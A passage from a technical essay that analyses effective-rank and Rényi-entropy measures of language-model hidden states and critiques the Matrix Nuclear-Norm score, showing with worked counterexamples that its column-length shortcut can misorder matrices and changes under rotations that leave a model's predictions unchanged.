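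Roy and Vetterli justify their definition with a result by Campbell about random vectors. Take R independent random vectors with M components each, and form every product of one component from each vector. Describing all these products exactly takes M^R coefficients, but a smaller number K is enough for a good approximation. As R grows, the R-th root of K approaches the effective rank, which is therefore the average number of significant dimensions per vector. This argument assumes that each vector's variance along direction i is σᵢ, but for token vectors it is σᵢ²/L. For hidden states, Campbell's result therefore supports the covariance effective rank and not RankMe.

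RankMe can also fall when the variance becomes more even. For example, suppose one direction has 90% of the variance and 100 others have 0.1% each. Moving half of the large share to a new direction, so that two directions have 45% each, raises the covariance effective rank from 2.2 to 4.1 but lowers RankMe from about 59.3 to 57.3. The two large singular values add up to more than the single one did, which reduces the 100 small ones' shares of the sum, and those shares account for most of RankMe.

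### Rényi entropies

Shannon entropy is one member of a family that Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. According to *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), Rényi partly wanted to show that other useful quantities share its logarithmic property, which means that the entropies of two independent distributions add when we combine them. The Rényi entropy of order q is

H_q = log(λ₁^q + λ₂^q + …) / (1 − q),

where the sum includes only the non-zero shares. Its exponential, D_q, is again an effective number. Ecologists call D_q the Hill number of order q and use it to measure the diversity of a population, with each λᵢ the share of one species.

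The order q controls how much small shares count. A share of 0.01 contributes 1 to the sum at order 0, 0.1 at order 1/2 and 0.0001 at order 2. At order 0 every non-zero share contributes 1, so D₀ is the rank, as *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) notes for a general family of diversity scores. The formula would divide by zero at q = 1, but it approaches Shannon entropy as q approaches 1, so D₁ is the covariance effective rank.

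Order 2 gives the participation ratio,

D₂ = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

which neuroscientists use to describe how many dimensions the activity of a network occupies. As q grows without limit, D_q approaches 1 divided by the largest share. That is the stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) uses orders 1, 2 and infinity in this way to describe the weight matrices of neural networks.

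The effective number D_q never rises as q increases, and it equals the rank for every q if all the non-zero shares are equal. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023) also show in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* that the stable rank lies between the participation ratio and its square root.

Papers do not use these names consistently, so two papers that report an effective rank may have measured different quantities. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "effective rank" for the trace of a matrix divided by its largest eigenvalue, which is the stable rank of the underlying vectors.

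### The nuclear norm is the order-1/2 case

At q = 1/2, the factor 1/(1 − q) is 2, so

H₁⸝₂ = 2 log(√λ₁ + √λ₂ + …).

Taking the exponential removes the logarithm and turns the factor of 2 into a square:

D₁⸝₂ = (√λ₁ + √λ₂ + …)².

Each √λᵢ equals σᵢ/√L. The sum in brackets is therefore the nuclear norm divided by √L. Writing N for the nuclear norm of the normalised matrix, we get

D₁⸝₂ = N² / L.

The previous section used N²/L as a lower bound on rank. That bound also follows from the fact that D_q never rises with q, which gives a bound on the other side as well:

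covariance effective rank ≤ N²/L ≤ rank.

RankMe gives a tighter upper bound on N²/L than rank does. The order-2 effective number of the unsquared shares pᵢ is (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …), which equals N²/L. RankMe is the order-1 effective number of the same shares, so it is at least as large. From largest to smallest, the measures are rank, RankMe, N²/L, covariance effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank.

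Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, prove part of this chain, that the participation ratio is at most Roy and Vetterli's effective rank, which is at most the true rank. They study LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a low-rank matrix to a weight matrix. In one set of experiments, the added matrices had an effective rank of only 361, although the rank was set to 896. To raise the effective rank, they added the participation ratio to the training objective, because they could compute it without finding singular values.

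For texts of equal length, sorting matrices by nuclear norm gives the same order as sorting them by order-1/2 entropy. A low nuclear norm also guarantees a low matrix entropy, because the entropy H is at most 2 log N − log L. A high nuclear norm is a much weaker guarantee of high entropy. For example, suppose a text has 500 tokens, one direction has 90% of the variance, and 498 others share the rest equally. N²/L is then about 64, but the covariance effective rank is only 2.6.

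### Where the identity appears in print

*Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* gives a general formula that includes the identity as a special case. The paper defines an effective rank of every order s, for both the singular values and their squares. Order 2 for the singular values and order 1/2 for their squares both give the squared nuclear norm divided by the squared Frobenius norm, which is N²/L for a normalised matrix.

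Quantum physicists use the same identity to measure entanglement. A pure state of two quantum systems corresponds to a matrix with Frobenius norm 1 and singular values cⱼ, and the density matrix of either system alone has eigenvalues cⱼ². A measure called logarithmic negativity equals the order-1/2 Rényi entropy of those eigenvalues, which is the logarithm of the squared nuclear norm. *Entanglement negativity in extended systems* (2012) derives this result, and the textbook *Principles of Quantum Communication Theory* (2020) proves it.

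*The Vendi Score* (2022) measures the diversity of n items from a table K of their pairwise similarities, in which every item has similarity 1 to itself. The score is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues of K/n. Pasarkar and Dieng extended the score to every order q. If the items are the tokens of a text, and their similarity is the cosine of the angle between their centred vectors, then the non-zero eigenvalues of K/n are the λᵢ. Matrix entropy therefore gives the original Vendi Score of the tokens, and N²/L is their Vendi score of order 1/2.

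In *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025) call the squared nuclear norm divided by the squared Frobenius norm the "nuclear rank". They compare an ordinary gradient step with a spectral step, which makes the non-zero singular values of the gradient equal. For a gradient G and incoming activations A, the guaranteed improvement from the spectral step is roughly the squared nuclear norm of G divided by the squared Frobenius norm of A. For the ordinary step, it is roughly the squared Frobenius norm of G divided by the squared spectral norm of A. The spectral step's guaranteed improvement is therefore at least as large when the nuclear rank of G is at least the stable rank of A. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* instead uses "nuclear rank" to mean the nuclear norm divided by the spectral norm.

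### Two spectra in opposite orders

Suppose two texts have 100 tokens each. In the first, two directions each have half the variance, so the eigenvalues are (0.5, 0.5). In the second, one direction has 90% of the variance and ten others have 1% each.

| Measure | Order on the λᵢ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9 and ten of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| RankMe | none (uses unsquared singular values) | 2 | 6.52 |
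| N²/L | 1/2 | 2 | 3.80 |
| Covariance effective rank | 1 | 2 | 1.74 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 2 | 1.23 |
| Stable rank | infinity | 2 | 1.11 |

The first matrix has two singular values of √50, so its nuclear norm is about 14.1. The second has one singular value of √90 and ten of 1, so its nuclear norm is about 19.5. The second matrix is more diverse by the nuclear norm but less diverse by matrix entropy.

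In the second matrix, the ten weak directions have a tenth of the variance but contribute 10 of the 19.5 units of nuclear norm. A single weak direction has a similar effect. If a matrix has all its variance along one direction and we move 1% of that variance to a second direction, N²/L rises from 1 to 1.20, while the covariance effective rank rises only to 1.06.

Such reversals can't happen if one spectrum can be turned into the other by repeatedly moving variance from a stronger direction to a weaker one, without making their shares more unequal. These moves never lower any of the Rényi effective numbers. Neither spectrum in the table can be turned into the other this way, because the first divides the variance more evenly between its top two directions, while the second has some variance in nine more. Which one is more diverse depends on how much those extra directions should count. The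 choice of order matters much less when all the directions have nearly equal shares, because every order above zero then gives nearly the same ranking for a given number of directions.

*Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) argues that the participation ratio and the entropy-based count "provide similar characterizations of effective dimensionality". However, the two measures can differ widely on language data. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, measured how varied the continuations of short text prefixes are by subtracting the matrix entropy of the prefixes alone from that of the prefixes and continuations together. For the training data of OLMo, an open language model, the effective number was 339 at order 1 and 67 at order 2.

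In most of these comparisons, the two orders agree. At both orders, the models' text is less varied than the training data for all three model families and every decoding method. But when the models sampled each token from their full predicted distribution, Pythia scored above GPT-Neo at order 1 (241.8 against 238.5) and below it at order 2 (49.0 against 49.6). The gap at order 2 is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the reversal could be due to chance.

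### Whether weak directions should count

Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of generated images, which would favour the nuclear norm over matrix entropy. In one of their tests, a collection contained four kinds of coloured shape, one of them rare. The order-1 score was about 3, while lower orders gave scores closer to 4. They recommend infinite order for detecting duplicates.

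*BenchScope* (2026) uses a higher-order measure, the participation ratio, to count how many independent abilities a set of AI benchmarks measures. It does so because an overestimate would make people too confident that the benchmarks cover a wide range.

A weak direction in hidden states could be noise, whereas a rare shape in a collection is certainly a real item. Suppose that a 500-token matrix has all its variance along one line, and noise spreads 0.01% of that variance evenly over 498 other directions. N²/L rises from 1 to about 1.5, while the covariance effective rank rises only to 1.002. Matrix entropy is therefore less sensitive than the nuclear norm to this kind of noise.

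*Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* reaches a related conclusion about estimating these quantities when independent random noise is added to every entry of an unknown matrix. For a p by q matrix, the best possible worst-case error in estimating the Frobenius norm grows like the fourth root of pq. The error for the nuclear norm is larger by a factor of about the smaller of p and q, ignoring logarithmic terms. The paper also shows that sums of even powers of the singular values are easier to estimate, and the participation ratio depends only on the sums of second and fourth powers.

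Order 1/2 makes sense if weak directions contain information that the model uses, and a higher order is safer if they are mostly noise. You can't tell which is true from the singular values alone.

### What changes without row scaling

The identity N²/L = D₁⸝₂ depends on row scaling. For an unscaled matrix with nuclear norm N and Frobenius norm F,

N²/L = (F²/L) × (N²/F²).

The first factor is the average squared length of the rows, and the second is the order-1/2 effective number. The nuclear norm of an unscaled matrix therefore depends on both the lengths of the rows and their spread across directions. If 16 token vectors of length 3 all lie along one line, the only non-zero singular value is 12, so N²/L is 144/16 = 9, although the rank is 1.

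Dividing N² by F² instead of L fixes this and gives a ratio of 1 here, but long rows still affect the ratio more than short ones.

Researchers who leave their matrices unscaled can reasonably treat the nuclear norm as a measure of size. *MI-Distillation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with gradients, the matrices that determine how training changes a model's weights. The researchers gave small Qwen2.5 models either short or long written solutions to 500 mathematics problems and examined the gradients in the attention blocks. They used the nuclear norm to measure the gradients' strength and Roy and Vetterli's effective rank to measure how many directions the gradients covered.

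The two measures moved in opposite directions for the larger models. In the model with 7 billion parameters, long solutions raised the average nuclear norm of the value-projection gradients from 2.08 to 3.36 but lowered their average effective rank from 11.1 to about 6.4. Long solutions therefore concentrated the gradients in fewer directions, and using the nuclear norm as a measure of diversity would lead to the opposite conclusion. If the ratio N²/F² fell in the same proportion as the effective rank, the Frobenius norm must have roughly doubled, which was enough to raise the nuclear norm despite the loss of spread.

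## The Matrix Nuclear-Norm score and its use of column lengths

The Matrix Nuclear-Norm score comes from image classification. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Discriminability and Diversity*, trained classifiers to give predictions with a large nuclear norm, a method they named Batch Nuclear-norm Maximization. In 2021 they replaced the singular values with column lengths, which are quicker to compute. Li and colleagues applied the formula and most of the argument to hidden states. But the argument depends on properties of probabilities that hidden states do not have, so a matrix whose rows all lie along one line can get the highest possible score.

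### Batch Nuclear-norm Maximization

An image classifier with C classes gives each image C probabilities. For a batch of B images, the probabilities form a matrix A with B rows and C columns. Its entries are never negative, and each row adds up to 1.

Cui and colleagues wanted to train a classifier on unlabelled images. People often do this by minimising the Shannon entropy of each row, which pushes the classifier to assign each image confidently to one class. But doubtful images then tend to go to the classes that already have the most images, and the classifier stops predicting the rare ones. Cui and colleagues looked for a quantity that rewards both confidence and variety, which they call discriminability and diversity.

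The Frobenius norm of A, a matrix with B rows of C class probabilities, serves as the measure of confidence. A row of C equal probabilities has length 1/√C. A one-hot row, which gives one class a probability of 1 and the others 0, has length 1. The norm therefore lies between √(B/C) and √B, and it equals √B only if every row is one-hot.

Cui and colleagues measure variety with rank. If every row of A is one-hot, rows for the same class are identical and rows for different classes are linearly independent, so the rank of A is exactly the number of classes that the classifier predicts. They argue that this remains approximately true when the Frobenius norm of A is near √B.

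The nuclear norm comes in through two inequalities. If D is the smaller of B and C, then

nuclear norm ≤ √D × Frobenius norm ≤ √(D × B).

The nuclear norm reaches the first limit when all D singular values are equal, and the Frobenius norm reaches the second when all the rows are one-hot. Cui and colleagues conclude that maximising the nuclear norm raises both variety and confidence. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) repeats this reasoning in an overview of the field. The inequalities do not prove this, because they only set upper limits on the nuclear norm. If a classifier's prediction for each of two images changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), the nuclear norm rises from 1 to 1.41, even though the classifier doesn't predict any more classes.

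For one-hot rows, we can compute the nuclear norm exactly. If nⱼ images go to class j, the singular values are the square roots of these counts, and

nuclear norm = √n₁ + √n₂ + … .

Suppose a batch contains three zebras and one sheep. Classifying all four as zebras gives a nuclear norm of √4 = 2, while classifying them correctly gives √3 + 1 ≈ 2.73. The Frobenius norm is 2 in both cases.

By this formula, the nuclear norm is larger when there are more classes and when the images are spread more evenly among them. With 36 images in three classes, it is about 10.4 if each class gets 12 images but only 7.8 if the counts are 34, 1 and 1. *On the Equity of Nuclear Norm Maximization in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) uses this to explain the method, arguing that maximising the nuclear norm implicitly evens out the predicted classes.

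Cui and colleagues misstate the condition in Fazel's theorem, and Li and colleagues repeat the error. Both groups write that the nuclear norm is the convex envelope of rank on matrices with Frobenius norm at most 1, but the theorem's condition is that the spectral norm is at most 1. On the smaller Frobenius-norm set, the nuclear norm is still a lower bound on rank, but not the tightest convex one. For example, a matrix with singular values (0.71, 0.71) has rank 2 and nuclear norm 1.41. It is not an average of other matrices in the set, so the envelope there equals the rank, 2. The error has little effect on the method, which needs only the lower bound.

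Fazel's theorem does not cover maximisation, so the evidence for the method is experimental. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Batch Nuclear-norm Maximization and Minimization for Robust Domain Adaptation*, tested it on Office-31, which has 4,110 images in 31 classes from three sources. They trained on labelled images from one source and tested on another. Average accuracy was 76.1% without any special method, 83.8% with entropy minimisation and 87.1% with nuclear-norm maximisation.

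The difference was much larger on I2AwA, where the labelled images cover 40 animal classes and the unlabelled ones include 10 more. On those 10 classes, accuracy was 7.2% with entropy minimisation and 39.7% with nuclear-norm maximisation.

Cui and colleagues' method also minimises the ordinary classification loss on the labelled images, which limits unjustified variety in the classifier's predictions. They found that even when a dataset has 126 classes of equal size, a random batch of 126 images leaves out about 36% of the classes, so predicting all 126 in every batch would be wrong. A score for a finished model has no second loss to limit it in this way.

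### Entropy and the Frobenius norm can rise together

Cui and colleagues state that the entropy of A and its Frobenius norm have "strict opposite monotonicity", meaning that whenever one goes up, the other goes down. Li and colleagues make the same claim in their first theorem. The claim is false, and two rows of three probabilities are enough to give a counterexample.

| Row | Shannon entropy | Length |
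|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.731 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 | 0.707 |

The row (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) has the higher entropy, which indicates a less confident prediction, but it also has the greater length, which indicates a more confident one.

Li and colleagues' proof shows that a row has its highest entropy and smallest length when its probabilities are equal, and its lowest entropy and greatest length when it is one-hot. They then conclude that entropy and length move in opposite directions everywhere in between, which does not follow. A row's length depends on the sum of its squared probabilities, so it always moves opposite to the Rényi entropy of order 2. Shannon entropy has order 1, so it can rise when the length rises.

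The claim is true for a single row with two classes, but it fails again with two rows. The rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have a mean entropy of 0.35 and a squared Frobenius norm of 1.50. Two rows of (0.86, 0.14) have both a higher mean entropy, 0.40, and a higher squared norm, 1.52.

This hardly matters for training a classifier, because maximising the Frobenius norm and minimising entropy both lead to one-hot rows. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the two gave almost the same accuracy on Office-31, 84.0% and 83.8%. It matters more for a score, because the models people want to compare rarely reach the extremes.

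### Column lengths in place of singular values

The 2021 paper replaced the nuclear norm with a sum, partly to make the calculation faster and partly because the usual way of finding singular values sometimes failed. In one set of tests with a single labelled image per class, a version of the method that used exact singular values did not converge in four of seven cases, which Cui and colleagues attribute to the singular value decomposition.

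Cui, Wang and colleagues state in their third theorem that if the Frobenius norm of A is near √B, the j-th largest singular value of A is approximately the length of its j-th longest column. The fast version adds up the D largest column lengths. Their published code does the same, sorting the column lengths and adding up the largest k, where k is the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions.

When every row is one-hot, the sum of the column lengths equals the nuclear norm. Each row has a single nonzero entry, so no row contributes to two columns, and the columns are orthogonal. The length of each column is therefore a singular value. For column j it is √nⱼ, where nⱼ is the number of rows whose nonzero entry is in that column.

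The sum of the column lengths is close to the nuclear norm when the rows are nearly one-hot. Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for each of the three zebras and the sheep. The column lengths then add up to 2.48, and the nuclear norm is 2.46. If the probability is only 0.6, the column lengths add up to 2.03, which is about 22% higher than the nuclear norm of 1.67.

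A short calculation explains the role of √B. Since each row adds up to 1, the square of its sum is also 1. Expanding the square gives the row's squared entries plus the products of its different entries. Adding over all B rows, we get

B = (Frobenius norm)² + the sum of the dot products of all ordered pairs of different columns.

These dot products cannot be negative, because probabilities are never negative. If the squared Frobenius norm is close to B, they must all be close to zero, so the columns are nearly orthogonal. The calculation uses the facts that each row of A adds up to 1 and that A has no negative entries.

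The fast sum also loses part of what Cui and colleagues wanted to measure. If all B rows are the same, column j has length √B times the probability of class j. The probabilities add up to 1, so the column lengths add up to √B no matter how confident the predictions are. The table shows this for two images and two classes.

| Predictions | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm | Sum of column lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
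| (0.5, 0.5) for both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) for both | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |

The nuclear norm separates all three cases, but the sum of column lengths is the same for a classifier that outputs (0.5, 0.5) for both images and one that confidently puts both in the same class. Cui and colleagues write that this sum reaches its minimum only when both rows are (0.5, 0.5), though every pair of identical rows gives the minimum. They may have missed this because their example lists the row lengths instead of the column lengths.

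In training, the fast version nevertheless did as well as the exact one. Both averaged 87.1% accuracy on Office-31. On Office-Home, a harder set with 65 classes, the fast version averaged 68.3% and the exact one 67.9%. These results show that the column lengths are a useful training signal for a classifier. Such a signal doesn't have to estimate the nuclear norm accurately, but a score has to order matrices correctly.

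### The algorithm of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues published the score in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. For one text, the computation has these steps:

1. Form the L by d matrix X from the text's last hidden states.
2. Centre X and scale its rows, which gives the normalised hidden-state matrix.
3. Compute the length of each column, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
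4. Sort the d column lengths from largest to smallest and keep the first D.
5. Add these D lengths and divide the total by L.

If c₁ is the largest column length, c₂ the next, and so on, the score is

MNN = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_D) / L.

In the paper's theory, D is the smaller of L and d. The squared column lengths add up to L, so the sum of any D column lengths is at most √(D × L). If a text has no more tokens than hidden dimensions, D equals L and the highest possible score is 1.

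Li and colleagues divide by L because they found that longer texts give larger sums. This overcorrects when the number of directions stays the same. A text whose variance is split equally among four directions has a nuclear norm of √(4L), so dividing by L gives 0.5 for 16 tokens and 0.25 for 64. Models with different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so using the same text does not guarantee equal L.

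The premises about confidence and variety do not hold for hidden states. Hidden states contain negative numbers, so the paper's Shannon entropy, which takes the logarithm of each entry, is undefined for them. Li and colleagues limit their theorem to matrices without negative entries, but the matrix they score has them, because every column adds up to zero before row scaling. The Frobenius norm cannot measure confidence either, because row scaling gives every model the same norm for a given text length.

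To measure variety, Li and colleagues follow the 2021 paper in counting the distinct positions at which the rows have their largest entries. In a classifier, that position is the predicted class, but in a hidden state it is only the dimension with the largest number, and counting such dimensions does not approximate rank. For example, the rows (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) all have length 1 and have their largest entry in the first position, so the count is 1, but the rank is 3.

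Rank has a sensible meaning for hidden states even without this indirect argument, so the score could still be useful if the column lengths approximated the nuclear norm well.

### The column-norm sum is never below the nuclear norm

For any matrix, the column-norm sum (the sum of its columns' lengths) is at least as large as the nuclear norm. The two are equal only if the columns are orthogonal.

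To prove this, let S be the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues that satisfies S² = XᵀX. The eigenvalues of XᵀX are the squared singular values of X, so the eigenvalues of S are the singular values of X. The diagonal entries of a symmetric matrix add up to the sum of its eigenvalues, so the diagonal entries of S add up to the nuclear norm of X.

Now compare the j-th diagonal entries on the two sides of S² = XᵀX. On the right is the squared length of column j of X. On the left is the sum of the squared entries in row j of S:

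cⱼ² = Sⱼ₁² + Sⱼ₂² + … + Sⱼ_d².

Here cⱼ is the length of column j, before any sorting. One of the terms on the right is Sⱼⱼ², so Sⱼⱼ is at most cⱼ. Adding over all the columns gives

nuclear norm = S₁₁ + S₂₂ + … + S_dd ≤ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_d.

The two sides are equal if and only if S is diagonal. This happens exactly when XᵀX is diagonal, which means that the columns of X are orthogonal.

The matrix A from the first section, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), illustrates this. It is symmetric with eigenvalues 3 and 1, so S is A itself. Its diagonal entries add up to its nuclear norm, 4. Each column has length √5, so the column-norm sum is about 4.47.

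This bound was known long before the score. In *Trace Lasso*, Grave, Obozinski and Bach (2011) use the nuclear norm to choose among correlated predictors in regression. They scale each predictor to length 1, multiply it by its weight, and put the results in the columns of a matrix, so the length of each column is the absolute value of its weight. They prove that the nuclear norm of this matrix lies between the square root of the sum of squared weights and the sum of the absolute weights. It equals the lower bound when all the predictors are identical and the upper bound when they are orthogonal.

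Any matrix without zero columns has this form, so the result applies to hidden states as well:

Frobenius norm ≤ nuclear norm ≤ column-norm sum.

For given column lengths, the nuclear norm's upper and lower bounds are fixed, and its value between them depends only on the correlations between columns. These correlations do not affect the sum of the column norms. Grave and colleagues chose the nuclear norm because they wanted a penalty that responds to correlation.

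The column-norm sum can be up to √d times the nuclear norm, because it is at most √d times the Frobenius norm, which never exceeds the nuclear norm. For a model with 4,096 hidden dimensions, that is a factor of 64.

For a normalised hidden-state matrix, the shares cⱼ²/L add up to 1, and each is the fraction of the variance in hidden dimension j. The squared column-norm sum divided by L is the effective number of order 1/2 for these shares, based on the Rényi entropies of the previous section. It is a soft count of the hidden *dimensions* in use, whereas the squared nuclear norm divided by L is a soft count of the *directions* in use. The two counts can differ because a single direction can involve every dimension.

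### Two matrices in the wrong order

Li and colleagues need the columns to be orthogonal or nearly so, as they state in one version of their proof. There they call orthogonality "a condition implied by" a Frobenius norm near √B, where B is the number of rows. The dot-product calculation above shows that this is right for a classifier's probabilities, but it requires rows that add up to 1 and have no negative entries, and hidden states meet neither requirement. After row scaling, the Frobenius norm is exactly √L for every text, so it always meets their condition on the norm, whether or not the columns are orthogonal.

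Two small matrices show the effect. Each represents a text of four tokens in a model with four hidden dimensions. Matrix P has two rows equal to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and two equal to (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Matrix Q has the rows (1, 0, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 0). In both matrices, each row has length 1 and the rows average to zero, so centring and scaling don't change them.

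| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 |
| Frobenius norm | 2 | 2 |
| Nonzero singular values | 2 | 1.41, 1.41 |
| Nuclear norm | 2 | 2.83 |
| Column lengths | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.41, 1.41, 0, 0 |
| Column-norm sum | 4 | 2.83 |
| Matrix Nuclear-Norm score | 1 | 0.71 |

All the tokens in P lie along one line, while those in Q spread equally over two directions. Q is therefore more diverse by nuclear norm, matrix entropy and rank. But P gets the higher score, which is also the highest any text can get. The shortcut gives the exact nuclear norm for Q, because its columns are orthogonal, and twice the nuclear norm for P, because its columns are identical.

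An earlier version of the proof assumes instead that the entries are "well-distributed" across the columns. P fully satisfies that condition, since all its entries have the same size, yet the approximation is as bad for P as it can be for any matrix with four columns. Li and colleagues also argue that hidden states are sparse, with the large values in a subset of the dimensions, but sparsity doesn't make the columns orthogonal either. For example, if every row is plus or minus (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), half of each row is zero, but the two nonzero columns are identical.

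P and Q are artificial, but the same problem arises in matrices without their special form. Suppose that half the tokens of a 500-token text have the same vector of length 1, pointing in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, and the other half have its negative. The nuclear norm is √500, about 22. The column-norm sum is about 1,140, or 51 times as much, because a random direction has a component in nearly every dimension. If every token instead has its own random direction, the nuclear norm rises more than twentyfold, to about 490, but the column-norm sum rises only to about 1,430.

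The full column-norm sum is therefore almost the same for the most collapsed text and for one that is nearly as diverse as possible. Keeping only the 500 longest columns, as D = L requires, reverses their order, with the collapsed text scoring about 0.69 and the diverse one about 0.37.

Real hidden states fall between these extremes, and the shortcut's error depends on how strongly their columns correlate. Li and colleagues remark that correlated columns may need a correction. The proof of the bound shows that, when the sum includes all the columns, the exact correction is the total of the differences cⱼ − Sⱼⱼ. For P, it is 2, half of the column-norm sum. But finding S in the usual way requires the eigenvalue computation that the score is meant to avoid, and the published algorithm has no correction step. A correction that uses only the column lengths could not work, because the 4 by 4 identity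 matrix has the same column lengths as P but a nuclear norm of 4. The correction would have to subtract 2 for P and nothing for the identity matrix.

### The score changes when the predictions do not

Changing the axes we use to write down a language model's hidden states can change the column lengths, and therefore the model's score, without changing its predictions.

Let h be the last hidden state of a token, written as a row of d numbers, and let W be the output layer, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The model computes hW to get one number per possible next token and turns these numbers into probabilities. Now choose a rotation, a d by d matrix R with RRᵀ = I. Replace h with hR and W with RᵀW. The product is

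(hR)(RᵀW) = h(RRᵀ)W = hW,

so every prediction is the same as before.

Rotating the hidden states by R turns the matrix X into XR. The mean row rotates along with the other rows, and rotation preserves their lengths, so the normalised matrix Z becomes ZR. Rotation doesn't change singular values, so the nuclear norm, matrix entropy and all the effective numbers of the previous section stay the same, but the column lengths generally change.

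A single rotation R reverses the order of P and Q. Its rows are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5).

| | Nuclear norm, before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Q | 2.83 | 0.71 | 1 |

The rotation turns the rows of P into (1, 0, 0, 0) and its negative, so one column has length 2 and the others are zero. It spreads the rows of Q over all four dimensions, and each column has length 1.

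This freedom exists for matrices of any size. For any normalised matrix, some rotation makes all the column lengths equal, which raises the column-norm sum to its maximum of √(d × L), however few directions the tokens occupy. Another rotation makes the columns orthogonal and lowers the sum to the nuclear norm. The second rotation would make the shortcut exact, but finding it requires the matrix's singular vectors.

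Engineers already rotate language models in this way. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for making models smaller, states as a theorem that an orthogonal transformation of the hidden states between blocks leaves a model's output unchanged if the weights undo it. This works in the many models that use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, because rotation doesn't change that number. *DFRot* (2024) goes through the steps for a model of the LLaMA type. It rotates the embedding table, counter-rotates each weight matrix that takes hidden states as input, rotates each one that outputs them, and counter-rotates the output layer.

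Some older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of a vector's entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this treats the direction in which all entries are equal differently from the others, so an arbitrary rotation changes the result. *SliceGPT* avoids the problem by first converting such models to RMSNorm. The simpler change to the last hidden states and the output layer needs no conversion, because nothing comes between them.

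People usually rotate models to store them with fewer bits per number, which is difficult when a few values are far larger than the rest. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models to remove these outliers so that they can run with 4-bit numbers. *RSQ* (2025) uses either a random rotation or a randomised Hadamard matrix, which is a larger matrix of the same kind as the R above, with random signs. Before any rounding, the original and rotated copies of a model compute the same function, so neither is better at any task, but their Matrix Nuclear-Norm scores can differ.

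Researchers who compare neural representations have long held that a measure should not change under rotation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues for this requirement. If the initial weights favour no direction, training by gradient descent on rotated activations leads to the same distribution of outcomes as training on the original ones, so the choice of axes is arbitrary.

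In practice, trained language models favour some of their axes. Most developers train them with an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the axes as special. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Park and colleagues replaced Adam with an optimiser chosen to avoid this and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The model did not develop the usual outliers.

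One could therefore defend the score as a measure of how evenly a trained model uses its hidden dimensions. This evenness is a real property of the model, but it depends partly on the optimiser and is not what Li and colleagues set out to measure.

### What massive activations do to column lengths

Massive activations make the score depend much more on the choice of axes, because they put very large values in a few fixed dimensions. If one hidden dimension accounts for most of the variation between tokens, its column takes up most of the total squared length, leaving the other columns short.

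Suppose one dimension has 90% of the variance in a 500-token text and the other 4,095 dimensions share the rest equally. That dimension's column has length 21.2, and each of the others has length about 0.11. The column-norm sum is about 474, compared with 1,431 if all the dimensions had equal shares. A rotation that spreads the dominant direction over all the dimensions can raise the sum to 1,431 without changing the nuclear norm.

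The column-norm sum also depends on the number of outlier dimensions. In the earlier example of a first token whose vector is 1,000 times as long as the others, nearly all the variance lies along one line after centring and scaling. For a text of 500 tokens, the sum is at least about 22 if that token's length comes from a single dimension, and at least about 45 if it comes equally from four. The variance lies along one line in both cases, so the nuclear norm can be the same.

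The size of the largest activations varies widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were 30 to 40, in the final layers. In models with very large activations in the middle layers, one or two directions there held 50 to 90% of the variance, compared with hundreds of directions in models without them. Comparing column lengths across model families could therefore reflect differences in outliers more than differences in how the models represent text.

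Massive activations affect the score less than they would in the middle of the network, because Li and colleagues use the last hidden states, where these activations have usually faded. They may not fade in every architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate channel used only for producing predictions. A massive activation reappeared in that channel, in a fixed dimension at the first token, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made it stronger.

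## What is lost by keeping only the largest dimensions

The Matrix Nuclear-Norm score adds up the lengths of only the D longest columns of the normalised hidden-state matrix. Li and colleagues describe this as "treating smaller contributions as noise". Whether they are right depends on what the omitted columns contain. The choice of D can also change which of two texts gets the higher score.

### Dropping directions and dropping columns

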